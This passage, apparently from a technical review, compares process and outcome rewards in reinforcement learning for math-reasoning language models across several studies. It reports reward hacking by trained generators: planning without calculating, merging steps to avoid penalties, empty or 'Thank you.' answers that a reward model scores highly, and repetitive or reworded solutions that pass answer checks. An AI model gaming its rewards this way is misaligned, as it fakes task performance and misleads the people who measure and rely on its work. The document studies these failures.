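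The zero makes more sense on PURE's own scale, which runs from −1 to 1. According to the model card, *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B*, a step's score is the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong. A step that is 30% likely to be right scores −0.4, so A's returns become −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmless fourth step would receive less than the faulty third. Negative scores also explain why the team didn't use the product of the step scores. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in a blog post that the product can't handle negative scores (two steps at −0.4 multiply to +0.16) and that it shrinks towards zero in long solutions.

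PURE multiplies each step's score by a weight that is close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for much better ones. The training code can then sum the weighted scores as usual and get roughly the lowest score.

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, the dataset used in 2023, but started from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Before using the PRM for training, they ran a best-of-N test in which it chose among 1,024 solutions per MATH problem from a different generator. It got 62.6% of the problems right, against 57.4% for majority voting. So a PRM that learned from GPT-4's mistakes can judge another model's work, at least when both the PRM and the other model are reasonably capable.

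They then trained three Qwen generators on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the generator they studied most closely. The figures for the runs with all 8,000 answers come from the team's training records, *Logs of PURE*.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 39.5% |
| Answer checks only | 48.3% |
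| PRM, summed | about 30% by step 80 |
| PRM, minimum | 49.3% |
| PRM, minimum, with answers to 800 problems | 53.3% |
| PRM, minimum, with answers to all 8,000 | 50.9% |
| PRM, summed, with answers to all 8,000 | 51.2% |

Training collapsed at around training step 25 when the reward was the sum of the step scores, both with the PRM alone and with answer checks on 10% of the problems. Using the minimum step score with the PRM alone worked about as well as answer checks, and runs that used the PRM reached the same accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test in about 30% of the training steps.

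The mixed reward's 53.3% is less impressive than it looks because almost all of its lead over answer checks comes from one small benchmark, AMC23. It scored 82.5% there against 60%, a difference of nine problems out of 40. Over the other four benchmarks, its lead is about half a point. Each figure also comes from the best checkpoint saved during training. But the mixed reward also came first with the other two generators, beating answer checks by 2.7 and 3.8 points, so some of the gain is probably real.

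The last two rows also weaken the case against summation, because the sum and the minimum performed equally well when every problem had an answer check. But answer checks don't always make summation safe. Gao and colleagues had them on every problem, and summation still ruined their generator. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, still uses summation. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes crediting each action with the sum of the rewards still to come. Its process rewards include penalties for mixing languages and for badly formed tool calls, which are much harder to exploit by adding unnecessary steps than a PRM's scores are.

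### Reward hacking with and without summation

When step scores were summed, PURE's generator learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. In one example, it listed seven sensible-sounding steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never calculated anything. Summing favoured planning because planning steps scored well, while calculations risked a low score.

Another failure came from the baseline, the typical reward that training subtracts to decide whether a solution did better than expected. One version penalised solutions for having more steps. PURE identifies steps by blank lines, so the generator stopped writing blank lines and produced its whole solution as one step.

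In the most persistent failure, the generator produced solutions with no steps, answering problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step from left to right without access to what follows, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even if no solution comes after it. Taking the minimum step score doesn't prevent this, because an empty solution has no bad step. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed this way. In the main experiment, this happened at training step 270, much later than the collapse under summation, and adding answers to 800 problems prevented it.

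Bad solutions can also pass an answer check. In a run with doubled process rewards, the generator began writing long, repetitive solutions that passed the check because they still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the reward from repetitive solutions, but the generator learned to repeat itself in different words.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (October 2026) found another version of thinking without solving in a video-editing agent trained on a fixed mix of process and outcome rewards. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely fixed this. The agent then scored 0.568 on the first three types of task, against 0.559 for training on outcomes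 alone, so the early process rewards did little for the final score.

### Why did the minimum fail in 2023?

Pan and colleagues had already tried using the minimum step score as the reward, and it did not help on GSM8K or MATH. Their version was very close to PURE's. Without discounting, the returns for A are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 if the final reward equals the minimum, and 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 under PURE. The returns differ only after the worst step. That difference could matter more for a weak generator, which may make a mistake early and keep writing, but it seems too small to make a failed method succeed.

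PURE also used no critic and instead compared each solution with seven others to the same problem. The lack of a critic probably wasn't decisive either, because Cheng and colleagues tested a version with one and it performed about as well.

The models are a likelier explanation. PURE's PRM had more than twenty times as many parameters as the 2023 one and started from a model built for mathematics. Its main generator could already solve 71.8% of the 500 MATH problems, so it wrote plenty of sound solutions that could be distinguished from flawed ones by their minimum step scores. When a generator fails on about 97% of problems, nearly every solution contains a terrible step, so the minimum is close to zero for almost all of them. The maximum still varies among such solutions, which may be why it worked best on GSM8K. But the product, which is never higher than the minimum, also raised accuracy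 on GSM8K, so near-zero rewards can't be the whole explanation.

Let's Reinforce Step by Step also used a KL coefficient of 0.2, while PURE used 0.001, which left PURE's generator much freer to change. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. It would be useful to run PURE's code with the 300-million-parameter PRM and change nothing else.

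## Process and outcome rewards in later training runs

Since 2023, several teams have trained generators on both process and outcome rewards, but they usually defined the terms differently. A process reward can be a reward model's score for each step, a measure of how much a step improves the chance of a right answer, or a match with the steps of a reference solution. An outcome reward can be a learned score or a check of the final answer. Some teams measured accuracy, others training speed, and very few checked whether the reasoning was sound.

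### Learned scores at DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a direct comparison of learned process and outcome scores in early 2024. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a version of PPO without a critic. The generator writes a group of solutions to each problem (64 in their main run), and GRPO measures each solution's reward $r_i$ against the rest of the group:

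$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With outcome supervision, every token in a solution gets this same advantage. With process supervision, GRPO standardises each step score against all the step scores in the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores for its own step and all later ones.

If the earlier solutions A (step scores 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9) and B (0.8 throughout) form a group of two, A's steps get advantages of −0.39, −1.28, −1.91 and 0.62. Training therefore discourages the faulty third step most and encourages the sound step after it. Padding a solution with extra steps helps less than it does under plain summation, because a step with an average score adds nothing. But an easy fifth step scored 0.9 would still raise the first step's advantage from −0.39 to −0.12.

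Shao and colleagues found that process supervision did better than outcome supervision on two benchmarks. They show this only as curves, and a later paper by other researchers put the gain at 1–2%. Both rewards were scores from trained models. An automatic method labeled each step by sampling several continuations from it and counting how many reached the right answer. The process reward model therefore learned which steps tend to lead to right answers, and no person judged whether the steps were correct.

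The generator had 1.3 billion parameters, the same as the one in the 2023 experiment, so a generator of that size can benefit from process rewards. This generator was much better at mathematics than the earlier one, though. Without mathematical pretraining, a DeepSeek model of this size solved 2.9% of GSM8K and 3.0% of MATH, close to the scores of Pan and colleagues' generator. After pretraining on DeepSeek's collection of mathematical web pages, it solved 23.8% and 13.6%.

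A year later, DeepSeek gave up learned rewards for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained a model, R1-Zero, using GRPO with equally weighted rewards for correct answers and correct format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The report lists PRMs as one of two failed attempts from early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, gives the reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs retraining.

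Reward hacking and retraining are just as much a problem for ORMs, and *DeepSeek-R1* rejects learned reward models for reasoning "whether outcome-based or process-based". DeepSeek's decision is therefore evidence for checking answers over using learned scores, but it is little evidence on whether feedback on steps is worse than feedback on whole solutions. The company kept learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but used the preference-based ones only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

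The other two reasons concern steps, which even trained people find hard to judge. Shao and colleagues report that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong, citing a discussion on the dataset's GitHub page. Long reasoning makes steps even harder to judge. R1-Zero learned to stop partway through a problem, write "Wait, wait", and go back over its work. In that kind of reasoning, a wrong attempt can be useful because it rules out an approach, but a PRM that scores correctness would penalise it. Under the minimum rule, one abandoned attempt could give the whole solution a low reward.

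### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a process reward shouldn't measure correctness at all. Restating the problem is a correct step, but it gets the generator no closer to the answer. They reward the change in the chance of success. Let $p_h$ be the probability that some model, which they call the prover, reaches the right answer if it takes over after step $h$. The reward for that step is

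$$p_h - p_{h-1}$$

They add this progress reward, multiplied by a weight, to the outcome reward. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.50 gets a progress reward of 0.20, while one that lowers it from 0.60 to 0.55 gets −0.05, even though the second solution is still more likely to succeed. The progress rewards across a solution's steps add up to the final chance minus the initial one, so padding a solution with extra steps adds no reward.

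The prover can't be the generator itself. Training on outcomes already favours a step according to how often the generator succeeds after taking it. Measuring progress means subtracting the generator's chance of success before the step, but that chance is the same whichever step it takes, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. Adding the generator's own progress as a reward would therefore only repeat what the outcome reward does.

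A very strong prover is no better, because it can solve the problem after almost any step. Its chance of success therefore doesn't change, and nearly every step gets a reward of zero. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success, rather than by the change in that chance, the generators learned only to rephrase the question.

A good prover is somewhere in between, and best-of-K selection is one way to make one. If the generator succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose a step raises the generator's own chance from 10% to 20%. With K = 4, the chance of at least one success rises from 34% to 59%, which makes the step's benefit much easier to detect. With K = 32, it rises only from 97% to almost 100%. Setlur and colleagues found that K = 4 worked best when they used progress scores to search for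 solutions.

The team used two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, as generators for reinforcement learning. Adding progress rewards improved the accuracy of both by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and the smaller one reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the iterations. The original 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both generators, though they soon overtook it. The sixfold figure excludes the computation needed for the progress scores, since the team had to sample many partial solutions from the prover to train the model that predicts them.

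The paper calls its baseline "ORM-RL", but the formula for it uses an answer check. If the code also used one, the result is stronger than the name suggests, because progress rewards improved on the kind of reward DeepSeek had chosen. The generator trained with progress rewards also solved more problems when it had many attempts at each. With 64 or more attempts, the 2-billion-parameter generator trained with outcome rewards did worse than an earlier version that had received only supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because its solutions had become too similar.

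### Step rewards learned from answer checks

A reward model trained only once goes out of date as the generator changes. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) keep theirs up to date by training it on the generator's latest solutions. Human step labels would be far too expensive for this, so their method, PRIME, uses only checks of the final answer. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed how to get step scores from a model trained only to judge whole solutions.

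The trick is to use a language model as the reward model and define its score for a solution $y$ as

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model's probability and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model. Training raises the score of solutions that pass the answer check and lowers the score of those that fail. The score for the whole solution is the sum of its tokens' rewards. At PRIME's setting of β = 0.05, a token earns about 0.12 if its probability under the reward model is ten times its probability under the reference model.

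A high reward therefore means that a token is typical of solutions that end correctly, though it may not be part of a valid step. PRIME gives feedback throughout the solution, but nobody has judged the reasoning, so it offers no obvious protection against trace errors. Human judgement might not have improved accuracy much, though the evidence is indirect. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found no further improvement from adding automatically generated step labels.

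Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator on mathematics and coding problems. The reward model started as a copy of the generator. They compared combining the token rewards with the answer check against using the answer check alone, under four reinforcement-learning algorithms. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks after 240 training steps. RLOO, their default algorithm, compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem, while REINFORCE does not.

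| Algorithm | Answer check only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |

The paper's headline figures, 2.5 times the sample efficiency and 6.9% better performance, come from the RLOO run and measure reward during training. On the tests, RLOO gained 4.1 points. GRPO and REINFORCE gained less than 2, and more than half of GRPO's gain came from solving two more problems on AIME 2024, which has only 30. Still, PRIME did better with all four algorithms. Each of its steps also takes more compute, because a second model as large as the generator scores the solutions and trains on them.

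Updating the reward model turned out to be essential. Cui and colleagues also trained a reward model in advance on 500,000 extra solutions from other models and then froze it. At first it distinguished right solutions from wrong ones quite accurately, but it got steadily worse as the generator changed. Even when it was updated instead of frozen, it did worse than the plain copy of the generator. This fits the suspicion that Pan and colleagues' PRM was weakened by training on another model's mistakes.

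### A theorem about step labels

PRIME recovers step rewards from feedback on whole solutions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain conditions, this requires little extra data. They consider a fixed set of $n$ solutions, each with $H$ steps. Process supervision gives the true reward for every step, while outcome supervision gives only the total. Their method estimates the step rewards by finding those whose sums best fit the totals, then trains on the estimates as if they were true step rewards.

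Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a generator $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average under the estimated step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, one of which must be the true one. The amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of steps. Solutions ten times as long could need a thousand times as much data, which is a lot, but theorists count it as mild because it isn't exponential.

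The important assumption is about $C$, the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio between how often the new generator takes a step in a given situation and how often that happens in the data. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the choices in the data are random, and the new generator always picks the first option. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, as with a robot that ends up in the same place either way, $C$ is 2, while the ratio for whole sequences is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The theorem shows that $C$ is enough for outcome supervision, which researchers had expected to depend on the ratio for whole sequences.

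For a language model, however, the situation normally includes everything written so far. Two solutions that differ in the first line never reach the same situation again, so $C$ at the last step is also 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss token-level training. The formula still holds, but it is much less useful here unless many different texts can count as the same situation.

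Their "outcome" also differs from an answer check because it is the sum of the true step rewards. Tyrion's solution would therefore lose marks for its false second step, even though its answer of 12 is right. We can fit an answer check into the theorem by setting every step's reward to zero except the last, but the theorem then applies only to reaching right answers, not to reasoning soundly along the way.

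The theorem also doesn't show that existing algorithms will learn equally well from both kinds of feedback. Jia and colleagues think any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms, so gains like those of Setlur and colleagues are compatible with the theorem. Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding progress under any prover leads to the same best generator as the original reward, while rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to a worse one. This supports using progress as the reward, though a generator in a real training run may never get near the best one.

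### Matching a reference solution

The later study closest in scale to the 2023 experiment is *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, New York University, July 2026). It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a generator with about half a billion parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO. The process reward was the share of the generator's steps that matched a calculation in GSM8K's human-written solution, with a penalty for writing more than one and a half times as many steps as that solution. This required no reward model. The outcome reward checked the answer, and three further runs combined the two rewards.

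| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.13% |
| Process only | 63.73% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |

The process and outcome runs differ by about 132 of the 1,319 test questions, or five standard errors, so the choice of test questions can't explain the gap. Random variation between training runs might account for some of it, since Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once. They call the differences indicative.

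The process run also had more information to learn from, because reference solutions gave it the intermediate numbers for every problem, while the outcome run had only the final answer. This is a fair test of whether reference steps are worth using when they exist. It doesn't show how a PRM would do without them, since a PRM's learned scores can be hacked in ways that a comparison with known numbers can't.

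Credit assignment probably doesn't explain the gain, because the paper's formula gives each solution a single process reward, much like the average rule of 2023, and GRPO applies it equally to every token. But the process reward does give partial credit. When all five of the generator's attempts at a problem are wrong, an answer check gives them all zero, so there is no difference in reward for GRPO to use and the generator learns nothing. A generator that solves a problem one time in three will fail all five attempts 13% of the time, and one that solves it 3% of the time will fail all five 86% of the time. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) also gives partial credit, by rewarding the good steps at the start of a failed solution, and reports better results than outcome-only training and earlier methods that used PRMs.

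GRPO's standardising can also magnify the process reward in a mixture. If all five answers are wrong, they all get the same outcome reward, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies any differences in their process rewards. A process reward weighted at 10% then has as much influence as one weighted at 100%. Palandye and colleagues suggest that conflicting signals made the 10% mixture do worse than the answer check alone. With one run each, the difference could also be due to chance.

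The results for reasoning were the opposite. On 45 test questions, the team checked each solution for contradictions, unsupported jumps and similar faults.

| Reward | Valid solutions | Steps matching the reference | Deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.00 |
| Process only | 0.22 | 0.64 | 6.49 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.49 |
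| Outcome only | 0.40 | 0.77 | 3.64 |

The process-trained generator was the most accurate but produced the fewest valid solutions, 10 out of 45, compared with 18 for the outcome-trained generator and 25 for the untrained model. The difference between the two trained generators falls just short of statistical significance if we treat the two sets of solutions as independent, but the drop from the untrained model is clear. The abstract describes the process-trained solutions as more valid and closer to the reference length, but the paper's measurements show the opposite.

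Part of the explanation may be that the process reward checked numbers and ignored the words around them. Tyrion's solution would probably earn full marks, since its numbers are right. But this doesn't explain why the process run also had the lowest share of matching steps, which its reward was supposed to increase. Either the 45 questions were unrepresentative or the training code rewarded something other than the published formula.

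*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of how models solve hard science questions, conjectures that training with answer checks leads models to guess an answer and verify it instead of deriving it, because the reward is the same either way. It suggests penalising bad reasoning during training, but leaves the controlled experiment to others. The New York study gives some reason for caution about how to do this. Adding 10% of an answer check to its process reward lowered accuracy by less than three points, and the share of valid solutions was 0.60 instead of 0.22.
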